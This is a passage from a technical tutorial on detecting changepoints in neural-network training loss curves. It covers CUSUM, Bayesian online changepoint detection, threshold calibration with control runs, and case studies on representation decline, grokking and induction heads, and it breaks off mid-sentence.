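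Romano, Eckley and colleagues run Page's recursion for every size of shift at once, so they don't have to choose one. They store the result as a set of quadratic curves, which lets them process a million values in less than a second. Their method is equivalent to comparing recent averages over every possible window. In one of their examples, a fixed window of 50 values quickly found a shift of 1σ but missed one of 0.2σ. Like ordinary CUSUM, their method looks for a change in a constant mean, so it needs residuals rather than the raw loss.

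### Exponentially weighted averages and Page-Hinkley

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart applies the exponential smoothing used in training dashboards to the residuals, with a weight λ on the newest value. It raises an alarm when the smoothed residual goes outside ±L√(λ/(2 - λ)), where L is usually about 3. In a Montana State University example with λ = 0.25 and L = 3, the limit is 1.13, and the smoothed residual reaches 1.17 at the same step as the CUSUM alarm. With λ near 0 the chart behaves much like CUSUM, and with λ = 1 it uses only the newest value, as a simple spike rule does.

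*ZClip* (2025) applies exponentially weighted averages to the gradient norm instead of the loss during pretraining. It compares each gradient's norm with recent ones and clips gradients whose norm is abnormally large. However, *K2-Horizon* reports that the gradient norm gave little warning of loss spikes in its runs.

The Page-Hinkley test is the same calculation as CUSUM for increases, but with the running mean in place of a fixed target. *NOMAD* (2025) defines the test statistic as the running total of x(t) - x̄(t) - δ, where x̄(t) is the mean of all values so far and δ is a tolerance. The test raises an alarm when this total exceeds its lowest past value by a set threshold.

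The running mean is a poor baseline for a raw loss curve. At step 10,000 of the illustrative curve, the mean of all earlier losses is about 2.90 nats and the current loss is 2.63. A Page-Hinkley test for falls would already have raised a false alarm, while a test for rises would miss a lasting rise of 0.2 nats.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) observes that machine-learning papers on Page-Hinkley rarely discuss the variation of the process. Without standardisation, the tolerance δ and the threshold are in nats. With δ = 0.005 and a threshold of 50, a lasting shift of 0.05 nats would take about 1,100 steps to cause an alarm, regardless of the noise level.

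### Bayesian online changepoint detection

CUSUM reduces the past to one number. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead keep a probability for every possible time of the last changepoint. They describe these possibilities by the run length r, the number of steps since the last changepoint. (The average run length of a detector is a different quantity.)

The method needs a hazard H, the assumed probability that a changepoint occurs at any given step. A constant hazard of 1/10,000 means changepoints are 10,000 steps apart on average. The method also needs a model of the data within a segment, which uses only the last r values to give a predictive probability π(r) for the new value.

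Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the level of each new segment has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance V. After r values that add up to s, the prediction for the next value is a normal distribution with

mean = s/(r + 1/V) and variance = 1 + 1/(r + 1/V)

When a new value arrives, each run length either grows by one or resets to zero. If P(r) is the probability of run length r before the update, the two unnormalised results are

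growth: J(r + 1) = P(r) × π(r) × (1 - H)

reset: J(0) = H × the sum of P(r) × π(r) over all r

Dividing the J values by their total turns them back into probabilities. In this version of the method, a reset places the changepoint just after the current value, so the old segment's model still predicts that value.

The next table shows the calculation for the residuals 0.3, -0.3, 3.0 and 2.8, with V = 4 and a hazard of 0.1. The hazard is unrealistically high so that four values are enough to show a change.

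| After the value | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.900 | | | |
| -0.3 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.840 | | |
| 3.0 | 0.100 | 0.317 | 0.042 | 0.541 | |
| 2.8 | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.530 | 0.034 | 0.288 |

Before the third value, run lengths 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.100, 0.060 and 0.840. Multiplying these by their predictive densities at 3.0, which are 0.073, 0.016 and 0.015, gives 0.0073, 0.0010 and 0.0124, with a total of about 0.0206. Each product is then multiplied by 0.9 and divided by that total to give the growth probabilities, which are 0.317, 0.042 and 0.541 for run lengths 1, 2 and 3. The reset probability, for run length 0, is 0.1. After this first high value, the most probable run length is therefore 3, which means the original segment is continuing. After the second high value, the most probable run length is 2, which places the changepoint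 just before the 3.0.

The probability of run length zero is 0.1 in every row because the hazard H is constant. The growth terms add up to (1 - H) times the sum of all the products, and the reset term is H times the same sum, so normalising gives run length zero a probability of H whatever the data. An alarm therefore has to use the total probability of all run lengths up to some limit. In the last row, the total up to r = 2 is 0.678.

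Some versions, such as the one in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2018), assign the new value to the new segment when the run length is zero, so the probability of a zero run length does depend on the data. Anyone setting an alarm needs to know which convention the software uses.

### How much evidence the hazard requires

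With a hazard of 1/10,000, a changepoint at any particular step has prior odds of about 1 to 10,000. If the old and new levels are both known and differ by one standard deviation, each value after the change adds 0.5 to the log-likelihood ratio on average. The ratio must reach ln 10,000, or about 9.2, to make the odds even, which takes about 18 values. Reaching a probability of 95 per cent takes about 24. In a given run, either number can be considerably smaller or larger by chance.

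The method needs more data if it has to estimate the new level, because a wide prior spreads its predictions over many levels that do not occur. It reaches even odds after about 22 values if the prior standard deviation for the level is 1σ, about 25 if it is 10σ, and about 30 if it is 100σ (2 nats with the illustrative noise).

The alarm's limit on run length must allow for this delay. If the alarm counted only run lengths up to 10, it would usually miss a shift of one standard deviation, because the correct run length would be about 18 by the time it became probable.

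The list of run lengths also grows by one at every step. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the tail of the distribution once its total probability falls below a threshold such as 10^-4. The average computation per step is then proportional to the expected run length, which is still 10,000 with this hazard. Dropping every individual run length below 10^-4 would be a mistake here, since each new candidate starts at that probability and would be removed before enough data arrived to support it.

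Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget*, keep a fixed-size list of candidate changepoints and report stable results with as few as 10 entries. A short list may drop the start of a small shift, because that candidate needs hundreds of values to become probable. Mellor and Shapiro (2013), in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, instead prune low-weight candidates at random. Candidates above a cut-off keep their weights. A candidate below it survives with a probability equal to its weight divided by the cut-off. If it survives, its weight is raised to the cut-off, which leaves each candidate's expected weight unchanged.

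### Applying the method to a falling loss

Adams and MacKay assume that the values within a segment are independent draws from one distribution, which in their Gaussian example means noise around a constant level. Their method therefore fits a falling loss with a series of constant levels, as PELT for jumps does. As the loss falls below the current level, a shorter run length predicts the latest values better, eventually by enough to outweigh the low hazard. On the raw illustrative curve, with a hazard of 1/10,000, the method would report a changepoint about every 50 steps around step 1,000 and every 300 to 400 steps around step 10,000.

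One fix is to run the detector on residuals from a fitted trend. Offline, a researcher can fit the trend to data on both sides of a suspected break, but online they have to extrapolate it from earlier steps. A straight line fitted to steps 9,000 to 10,000 of the illustrative curve, without noise, is only 0.003 nats too low at step 11,000. By step 15,000 it is 0.029 nats too low, or about 1.5σ, and a detector looking for rises would report a false break.

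*Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression* (2013) applies Page's idea to regression residuals and compares the detector with a boundary that rises over time. A rising boundary helps because errors in the fitted coefficients affect every later residual, so their effect on the sum grows. The boundary cannot correct for a trend of the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a curve.

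The other repair is to fit a regression within each segment. Knoblauch and colleagues do this with Bayesian linear regression, so every candidate run length has its own coefficients. As with CPOP, fitting straight lines would still produce some false changepoints on a bending curve. Regressing the loss on a constant and t^(-0.3) would match the illustrative curve exactly. The exponent has to be chosen in advance, because the simple update formulas only work when the model is linear in its unknown parameters.

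Regression makes the detector slower because it has to estimate more for each new segment. If a kink doubles the slope at step 10,000, the detector needs about 400 steps to reach even odds when both slopes are known, and more when the coefficients are unknown.

Residuals are the better input when control runs give a reliable trend, because a drop then stays visible for as long as it lasts. But any error in the trend also counts as evidence of a change. Regression within segments suits a run that has no good control or whose slope may change several times, because it fits a new slope after each change.

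### Spikes and robust versions

The standard Bayesian method is very sensitive to outliers. With a hazard of 1/10,000 and a prior standard deviation of 10σ for the level, a single value about 4.8σ from a well-established level is enough to make a new segment more probable than the old one. The illustrative spike of 0.3 nats starts at 15σ.

Knoblauch and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the borehole measurements that Adams and MacKay had used, but left the outliers in. With the standard method, zero was the most probable run length 145 times, and more than 90 per cent of the changepoints declared in this way were false. Choosing the single most probable set of changepoints instead still mislabelled eight outliers as changepoints.

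Knoblauch and colleagues show that assuming heavy-tailed noise, such as a Student t distribution, barely helps with this problem. It makes an outlier more probable under the current segment but also under a new one, and the decision depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. They replace the usual Bayesian update with one in which a value's influence declines once it is far from the prediction. For Bayesian linear regression, they prove that with suitable settings a single outlier can never make a changepoint more probable than continuing the segment. On the borehole data, their method mislabelled no outliers. It took up to half a second per value, which is too slow for many data streams but fast enough for a large training run.

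Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, get a similar effect with formulas that need no approximation, and their method runs more than ten times faster. They tested it on ten simulated series of 600 values, each with six changepoints and 2 per cent outliers. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Share of reported changes that were real | Share of real changes found | Detection delay |
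|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| Robust | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.64 |

The difference in delay is small compared with the variation between series. Both methods were also run on stock-market data from a day in 2013 when a false news report made the Dow Jones index drop and recover within minutes. The standard method reported three changepoints, and the robust one reported none.

These results may not carry over fully to loss spikes, because a spike that lasts 30 steps resembles a short segment more than an isolated outlier. Altamirano and colleagues also set one of their constants using the complete data set, which is not available during training, although they found that the results depended little on it. They leave regression within segments to future work, so on a loss curve their method would have to be applied to residuals.

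In a CUSUM for falls in loss, a spike pushes the sum down to zero and erases the evidence collected so far, which delays the alarm if a transition is under way. Limiting each residual to between -3 and 3 reduces the damage from very short spikes. *Sequential change point tests based on U-statistics* (Kirch and Stoehr, 2019) describes a sequential Wilcoxon test, which uses the order of the values, so the height of an extreme spike makes no difference.

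Predicting a spike before it starts is a separate task. Karlov and Kravatskiy found that several simple statistics of the loss, including its minimum, gave advance warning of all 23 spikes in a test on a transformer.

### Gradual changes

CUSUM can detect gradual changes as well as sudden jumps. Auburn University's *INSY 7330-6*, another set of course notes, describes it as mainly a way to detect gradual shifts or trends. For the earlier S-shaped drop of 0.05 nats with a time constant of 500 steps, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises an alarm about 580 steps before the middle of the drop, when roughly a quarter of it is complete. This calculation assumes that the trend is accurate and ignores noise.

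That result depends on a trend that does not follow the drop. If the researcher refits a straight line to the latest 1,000 values at every step, the residual from the drop never exceeds 0.0016 nats, or 0.08σ. This is well below the slack, so the same CUSUM would probably miss the whole transition. Freezing the trend for a few thousand steps at a time avoids this but lets the extrapolation error grow.

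The Bayesian method with constant levels would represent the same drop as several small jumps, which an analyst could mistake for separate transitions. Regression within segments would describe the drop better, by fitting a steeper line through its middle, but would take longer to detect it.

### Correlated noise

Both methods can mistake the slow drift of correlated noise for a shift. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) applied a two-sided version of Page's recursion to correlated data. Running it on every sample produced about ten times too many alarms, so the detector used averages of 100 samples instead. The slack and threshold were set using 20 recordings in which nothing had changed.

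Averaging solves the problem only if the blocks are much longer than the correlation lasts. In the earlier example of a slow component hidden under batch noise, the correlation lasts about 1,000 steps, so the averages of neighbouring 100-step blocks would be strongly correlated.

For AR(1) noise with a known correlation, an analyst can subtract the predictable part of each residual, which is 0.9 times the previous residual when the correlation is 0.9. After its first step, a lasting shift of one standard deviation of the original noise is then only 0.23 standard deviations of the remaining noise. Knoblauch and colleagues build the same correction into the Bayesian method by using autoregressions within segments.

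### Choosing between CUSUM and the Bayesian method

CUSUM is preferable when control runs provide a good trend and the researcher wants to detect a lasting drop of at least a certain size. It has only two settings, and running it on the control runs shows how often it raises false alarms.

The Bayesian method is more useful when a run may contain several changes of unknown size, or when the researcher wants a range of plausible times for the latest change. The accuracy of its probabilities depends on how well the assumed hazard, prior and noise fit the data. On 21,600 values of network traffic, Wang and colleagues' version reported 1,280 changepoints with default settings, but 86 after they estimated the prior from the first few values.

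Neither the Bayesian method nor CUSUM was better on both tests. On a simulated series of a million values, with a new normal distribution every 10,000 values, the Bayesian method located every changepoint exactly and CUSUM made large errors. On a smaller benchmark, CUSUM did better, with an error score of 38 compared with 988 for the Bayesian method. The simulated series matched the Bayesian model's assumptions almost perfectly, but a loss curve does so only after its trend and correlation are carefully removed.

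## Choosing a threshold: false alarms, misses and delay

A detector checks every logged value, so it can raise many false alarms in a run even if a false alarm is unlikely at any one step. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever a standardised residual falls outside ±3. If nothing has changed and the noise is normal, this happens with probability 0.0027 at each step, or about 270 times over 100,000 independent steps.

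Widening the limits to ±5 standard deviations cuts the expected number of false alarms to about 0.06, but the rule then misses nearly everything except large jumps. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, a residual crosses the limit only about once in 32,000 steps. CUSUM detects such a shift much sooner because it adds up evidence from many steps, but raising its threshold also reduces false alarms while making it slower to detect real shifts or more likely to miss them.

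### Average run length

The average run length is the mean number of steps before a detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed. For the ±3 rule it is 1/0.0027, or about 370 steps. A rule that checks only one side raises half as many false alarms, so its average run length is about 741 steps (Maghsoodloo, 2013, *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*).

Nguyen and Wang (2026) prove in *Statistical process control via p-values* that the average run length is at least 1/α if the chance of a false alarm at each step is at most α, whatever happened at earlier steps. If α limits only the overall chance at each step, and the steps may depend on one another in any way, the guaranteed minimum drops to (1 + 1/α)/2, or about 186 steps for the ±3 rule. In the worst case, the dependence spaces the false alarms so evenly that every run has one by step 1/α.

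An average run length also has to be long compared with the run. When nothing has changed, the time to the first alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution, as *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows for a broad class of detectors. The chance of at least one false alarm in T steps is then about

1 - e^(-T/ARL)

where ARL is the average run length. If the average run length equals the length of the run, 63 per cent of unchanged runs produce a false alarm. With an average run length of one million, the figure for a run of 100,000 steps is 9.5 per cent.

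*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies this conversion to heart-attack patients. With an average run length of 180 measurements, 28 per cent of patients whose potassium never changed should trigger an alarm within 60 measurements. Among survivors, 39 per cent triggered one. With a stricter threshold, the expected rate was 5 per cent and the actual rate was 23 per cent. The paper concludes that potassium levels change in survivors too, although noise that does not fit the model could also cause extra alarms. The same ambiguity arises when a detector raises more alarms than expected on training runs that supposedly contain no change.

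Monitoring several curves at once shortens the wait for a false alarm. If a researcher tracks the loss on 1,000 independent groups of tokens, and each detector has an average run length of one million steps, the first false alarm comes after about 1,000 steps.

### The CUSUM trade-off

David Siegmund's approximation gives both the average run length and the detection delay of a one-sided CUSUM. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, write it as

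ARL = (e^(-2Δb) + 2Δb - 1) / (2Δ²), with b = h + 1.166 and Δ = δ - k

Here h is the threshold, k the slack and δ the shift in standard deviations. If Δ is zero, the formula becomes b². Setting δ to zero gives the average run length, and any other δ gives the average delay for a shift of that size, counted from a sum of zero. A two-sided CUSUM runs one sum for rises and one for falls, and combines their run lengths as

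1/ARL = 1/ARL⁺ + 1/ARL⁻

If k = 0.5 and h = 5, then b is 6.166. With no shift, Δ is -0.5 and each side has an average run length of about 940 steps, so the two sides together have an average run length of about 470. For a shift of one standard deviation, Δ is +0.5 and the delay is about 10 steps. A training run of 100,000 steps would contain about 210 false alarms.

Raising h to 12.65 increases the average run length to about one million steps, more than 2,000 times as long, while the delay rises only from 10 steps to 26. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives the general result that the average run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows in proportion to it, provided the shift is the one the detector was designed for.

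Raising the threshold delays detection much more when the shift is small. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations is below the slack of 0.5, so the alarm depends on a lucky run of noise, which becomes exponentially rarer as h rises. The delay grows from about 140 steps at h = 5 to about 7,900 at h = 12.65.

### Retuning the slack

The remedy is to choose k for the smallest shift of interest. Bourazas's lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), describe k = 0.5 as a common default, which suits a shift of one standard deviation. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the best k is 0.125, and h must rise to 43 to keep the average run length at one million. The table gives the average delays from Siegmund's formula.

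| Slack k | Threshold h | Average run length | Delay for 0.25σ | Delay for 1σ | Delay for 2.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 470 | 140 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 12.65 | 1,000,000 | 7,900 | 26 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 23.7 | 1,000,000 | 620 | 32 | 11 |
| 0.125 | 43 | 1,000,000 | 320 | 50 | 19 |

With noise of 0.02 nats, the three shifts are 0.005, 0.02 and 0.05 nats. Retuning the slack k to 0.125 shortens the delay for the smallest shift by a factor of about 25, but roughly doubles it for the middle shift and nearly triples it for the largest. If the size of the change is unknown, a slack of 0.25 is a reasonable compromise, because every delay in its row is at most about twice the shortest available at that average run length.

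### What each error costs

The right average run length depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose a false alarm costs as much as c steps of delay, and the run contains one shift of one standard deviation. With k = 0.5, raising h by 1 adds two steps of delay and divides the number of false alarms by about 2.7. Balancing the two gives the lowest total cost when

ARL ≈ cT/2

For T = 100,000 steps, an average run length of one million is therefore right if a false alarm is as bad as 20 steps of delay (c = 20). If an alarm only saves an extra checkpoint, c may be much smaller. If it stops the run, c may be in the thousands. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay study the factory version of this problem, choosing the threshold, the sample size and the time between samples to keep both cost and delay low.

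The loss-spike monitor in *K2-V2* uses different thresholds for raising an alarm and for restarting training automatically. It raises an alarm only if the loss stays above a lower limit throughout a recent window and also reaches a higher limit. The lower limit filters out single-step fluctuations, and the higher one prevents alarms when the loss is high but stable. Automatic restarts require a longer window and stricter limits.

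### How much data a jump needs

After the run, a researcher can compare the average of n values before a candidate step with the average of n values after it. With independent noise, the difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A jump of D nats is z standard errors from zero when

n = 2(zσ/D)²

If the threshold is z standard errors, a jump of exactly that size is detected only half the time, because noise is as likely to reduce the measured difference as to increase it. Replacing z with z + 1.28 in the formula gives the jump size that is detected 90 per cent of the time. The table uses σ = 0.02 nats and z = 5, a threshold strict enough to allow for a search over many steps.

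| Jump, in nats | Values on each side, 50% chance | Values on each side, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.005 | 800 | 1,300 |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.0002 | 500,000 | 790,000 |

The last row is the rare skill from the dilution example, which lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000. In a run of 100,000 steps, even a jump in the middle has to be about 0.0006 nats to reach five standard errors. This assumes that the researcher knows the trend perfectly, whereas the Multi-Power Law had typical errors of 0.005 to 0.007 nats. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps, the number of values needed rises from 500,000 to 9.5 million.

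A better choice of tokens can therefore help far more than adding data, which is often the wrong remedy. About 52 tokens in a batch of 524,000 would use the rare skill. If their losses are independent with a standard deviation of 3 nats, their average loss has a standard deviation of about 0.4 nats, and learning the skill lowers that average by 2 nats. Four such averages on each side of the change would then give a 90 per cent chance of detection, provided the researcher knew which tokens to average.

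### What a null result rules out

If a detector raises no alarm, the useful question is how large a change it would have found. For a comparison of two averages, the smallest jump with a 90 per cent chance of detection is

D = (z + 1.28) σ√(2/n)

With 2,000 values on each side and the same σ and z, D is about 0.004 nats. A researcher could then report that a lasting jump of 0.004 nats or more, at any step with 2,000 usable values on each side, would probably have triggered an alarm. That makes a gain of 2 nats on 0.2 per cent of tokens unlikely, but does not rule out a gain of 1 nat on 0.3 per cent.

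The statement also has to specify the shape of the change, because a detector that reliably finds a sudden jump of 0.004 nats may miss a much larger drop spread over 2,000 steps, particularly if the fitted trend follows the drop.

Adding artificial changes to real logs tests the whole procedure. The researcher takes runs without the change, adds a drop of known size and duration at a random step, and repeats every part of the analysis, including spike removal and trend fitting. The share of drops detected at each size shows directly how small a change the procedure can detect. If the detector finds 90 of 100 drops, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 82 to 95 per cent.

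The test is more sensitive when the step to check is known from independent evidence. If a prefix-matching score shows when induction heads formed, the researcher can test the loss at that step alone, with a threshold of z = 1.96 instead of 5. In the example with 2,000 values on each side, this lowers the smallest detectable jump from 0.004 to 0.002 nats.

### Calibrating by simulation

Siegmund's formula assumes independent normal noise, so it can be badly wrong for a real log. If the residuals follow an AR(1) process with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, their long-run variance triples. Allowing for this reduces the calculated average run length of the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 12.65 from one million steps to a few hundred.

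Simulation can account for correlated noise, as it can when searching for a break after the run. The researcher simulates 1,000 runs with no change and records the largest value the CUSUM reaches in each. Setting the threshold at the 50th largest of these values produces a false alarm in about 5 per cent of runs with no change. Each recorded value is the maximum over a whole run, so the threshold already accounts for repeated checks.

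Calibration by simulation depends on how realistic the simulated noise is. Nguyen and Wang point out that it is valid only under the simulation's assumptions. Resampling long blocks of real residuals keeps their short-term correlation and unusual values, but breaks up any drift that lasts longer than a block. A simulation based on one run also leaves out differences between runs.

### Calibrating on control runs

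Control runs include those differences. The researcher applies the detector to n runs known not to contain the change and sets the threshold at the highest value it reaches in any of them. Suppose the new run also contains no change and is exchangeable with the controls, meaning that shuffling the n + 1 runs would not affect any probability. Each run is then equally likely to have the highest maximum, so the chance of a false alarm in the new run is

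1/(n + 1)

Four control runs give a false-alarm chance of 20 per cent, and reducing it to 5 per cent takes 19 control runs. Runs are plausibly exchangeable if they differ only in their random seeds, but not if they have different learning-rate schedules.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) generalize this idea in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. To get the p-value of a new case, they add one to the number of controls at least as extreme, then divide the total by n + 1. They stress that the guarantee holds on average over possible sets of controls, so a researcher with an unlucky set may see too many false alarms every time they use it.

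If a researcher sets the threshold at the highest of n control maxima, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds x is (1 - x)^n. With 19 controls, the rate averages 5 per cent but has a 14 per cent chance of exceeding 10 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, the researcher needs 59 controls. Few laboratories could afford 59 copies of a large training run, so this kind of calibration suits small models best.

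*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of failure alarms for robots, had only five calibration runs on real robots. Setting the threshold at the highest of five values gives a 17 per cent chance of a false alarm, so five runs could not support the study's usual 10 per cent threshold. Its simulations also show why the controls used to set a threshold must not contain the event of interest. When the threshold was updated only after successful episodes, the monitor flagged 94 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 8 per cent of successes. Updating it after failures as well raised the threshold, and the monitor then flagged only 29 per cent of failures.

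A very high threshold does not make up for having few controls. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) compared healthy and degrading training branches of a small language model. With two seeds for calibration and a third for testing, the alarm went off on the healthy test branch in all three combinations, despite thresholds of 12 to 20 standard deviations. The standard deviation measured variation within a seed, which was smaller than the differences between healthy seeds. Measuring each branch relative to its own starting point removed one of the three false alarms. The other two came after 140 and 240 steps, whereas the degrading branches set off the alarm within 60 steps. Held-out loss was the faster monitor in this test.

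Small tests also leave false-alarm rates uncertain. One of Karlov and Kravatskiy's detectors raised no alarm on 10 unchanged runs, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 26 per cent. In another of their tests, a brief increase in the learning rate left some of a network's internal channels inactive. A comparison based on training loss detected this in all 21 affected runs, but also raised false alarms in 8 of 31 comparison runs, or about a quarter.

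### Kakati: a decline while the loss improved

Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested three standard detectors on an internal change in small image encoders, where the time of the change was known. These networks turn an image into a list of numbers called features. They were trained without labels using LeJEPA, an objective that rewards similar outputs for two views of the same object. A regulariser, SIGReg, pushes the outputs towards a standard normal distribution to keep them from all becoming identical.

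The images came from a simulator of particle showers, so Kakati knew the two shape values and the energy behind every image. At each saved checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder and fitted linear predictors of these three values from its features. The predictors' average R² on separate images, called readability, measures how easily the three values can be read from the features. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, then dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak. The training loss kept trending downward throughout.

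Kakati tested alarms from three detectors (CUSUM, an exponentially weighted moving average and Page-Hinkley) on 41 runs, of which 28 declined and 13 did not. Two declines came too close to the end of the analysed period to score, leaving 26. A detector's first alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the onset. Kakati defined the onset as the first checkpoint after the peak where readability had fallen by a fifth of its total drop.

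The thresholds came from four control runs for each of two network configurations. The controls used a different distribution of shapes, on which no run declined. Each threshold was 1.1 times the highest value a detector reached on the controls. Kakati tried two ways of scaling the data, one based on each run's early epochs and the other on the typical change in the controls at the same epoch.

On the training loss, the best combination of detector and scaling gave a timely alarm in only 4 of the 26 declines. The best results for any signal were 9 of 26, which three signals reached:

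| Signal | Timely alarms, of 26 declines | Alarms in the 13 runs without a decline |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 9 | 2 |
| α-ReQ, how quickly the variance of the features falls off across directions | 9 | 5 |
| TwoNN, an estimate of how many dimensions the features occupy | 9 | 6 or 7 |

RankMe, a measure of how evenly the features spread over directions, reached 6. These counts overstate how well the detectors work, because Kakati picked the best after trying many combinations of signal, detector and scaling. SIGReg's count also came from the scaling that used epochs 30 to 60 of each run as the baseline. Seven of the 26 onsets fell in that period, so the baseline for those runs included part of the decline.

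Having only four controls helps to explain the false alarms. Even if the runs were exchangeable, a threshold set at the highest control would have a 1/(n + 1), or 20 per cent, chance of a false alarm, which the extra factor of 1.1 would reduce somewhat. SIGReg's rate of 2 in 13 is consistent with that, but TwoNN's rate of about half is much higher. The 1/(n + 1) rule does not strictly apply here because the controls came from a different image distribution, and Kakati claims no guaranteed false-alarm rate.

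A mistaken version of LiDAR, another measure of how features spread, did detect the decline reliably. LiDAR compares groups of related images, and Kakati had first built the groups with the wrong kind of variation. With the second type of scaling, CUSUM and the moving average on this version gave timely alarms in 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm. With correctly built groups, LiDAR gave timely alarms in only 3. The mistaken version would not work as a monitor in ordinary training, because building its groups requires knowing which hidden values to vary. It does show that these detectors can find the decline in a suitable measurement of the features.

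Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss did no better than taking the last one. In every declining run, the lowest-loss checkpoint came at or after the onset. With either method, the chosen checkpoint's readability was a median of 0.21 below that of the best checkpoint.

Kakati's evidence comes from one image generator, encoders of mostly 0.7 million parameters and a simplified version of LeJEPA. A different training objective on the same images produced no decline. Lower readability means the three values became harder for the tested predictors to recover, but the information may still be present. The loss series had only one value every ten epochs from epoch 30 onwards, so a detector had few values to use for a timely alarm. Other detectors, denser data or better-matched controls might have given better results. The three detectors usually missed the decline in readability when run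 on the loss, but the loss may still have contained some trace of it.

### A threshold table for grokking

Grokking is a delayed transition in which a network first fits its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) looked for warning signs of grokking in small transformers learning addition modulo 97. They recorded the log-probability of the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples, then measured how poorly a simple linear model described changes in the distribution of these values. Their alarm goes off when this error exceeds a chosen multiple of the run's baseline.

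The alarm was tested on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not. A detection counted only if it came before test accuracy reached 99 per cent.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected, of 5 | False alarms, of 12 | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline, once | 5 | 11 | 1,774 |
| 10 times the baseline, in two successive windows | 4 | 6 | 1,068 |
| 20 times the baseline, once | 2 | 3 | not reported |

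The loosest rule caught every transition but also raised an alarm in almost all the other runs. Under the middle rule, which Wang and colleagues chose in advance, 6 of the 10 alarms before any transition were false. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well the error separates the two groups, was still 0.93 out of 1. This measure covers all possible thresholds, so it can be high even when the chosen threshold performs poorly.

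With so few runs, the middle rule's 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 28 to 99.5 per cent for its detection rate and 21 to 79 per cent for its false-alarm rate. The median warning of 1,068 steps excludes alarms that came after the transition. On another 16 runs with different random seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and missed the transition in all 5 runs that grokked.

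## Checking what a bump means: the case of induction heads

The bump that accompanies induction heads is the best-known case in which researchers have linked a break in the loss curve to a change inside the network. Most of their checks would also work for other bumps.

### The window and the in-context gain

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. The smaller ones had one to six layers and trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the training loss showed a bump in the same period. They say this is the only place in training where the loss is not convex. Their claim describes plotted curves, so we would still need a convexity test to show how often noise produces a similar bump.

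The evidence for an abrupt change is strongest in the small models, which have a snapshot every 50 steps. The larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, have snapshots only at step numbers that double each time, so most of them have a single snapshot inside the window.

Over the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measure this by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This in-context gain was below 0.15 nats before the window. After the window, it stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, at every model size.

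The gain is the difference in loss between two token positions, so its rise of about 0.25 nats is not the height of the bump. The invented losses below show three ways the gain could rise from 0.15 to 0.40 nats.

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | In-context gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.00 | 3.85 | 0.15 |
| Only the later token improves | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.40 |
| Both improve | 3.70 | 3.30 | 0.40 |
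| The earlier token gets worse | 4.25 | 3.85 | 0.40 |

If other positions behaved like these two, the aggregate loss would fall in the second and third rows and rise in the last. Damaging the model can even increase the gain. Olsson and colleagues found that switching off most heads other than induction heads appeared to raise it, probably because ordinary prediction got worse, leaving more loss for copying to reduce. The height of the bump has to be measured on the loss curve itself, after subtracting a trend.

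### Schedule changes and the one-layer control

A scheduled change in the training settings is the most obvious rival explanation for any bump. In the small models, the learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens. Weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters, dropped at step 4,750, or about 5 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues conclude that neither change caused the transition, but weight decay changed at the very end of the transition window, and they describe the learning-rate warm-up as falling within the transition's range.

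The one-layer models provide better evidence than the dates. They serve as control runs because they trained on the same schedule, with the same tokens in the same order. A bump caused by the schedule would have appeared in their loss curves too. The change in weight decay left a slight deviation at the same step in every model's curve, including theirs, but the one-layer models showed no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little from context.

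A control with fewer layers is imperfect because depth affects many things besides induction. For example, a rising learning rate might speed up learning more in a two-layer network than in a one-layer one. Olsson and colleagues call the comparison weak evidence on its own.

### Moving the transition

They therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. Their "smeared key" model mixes each key with the one before it:

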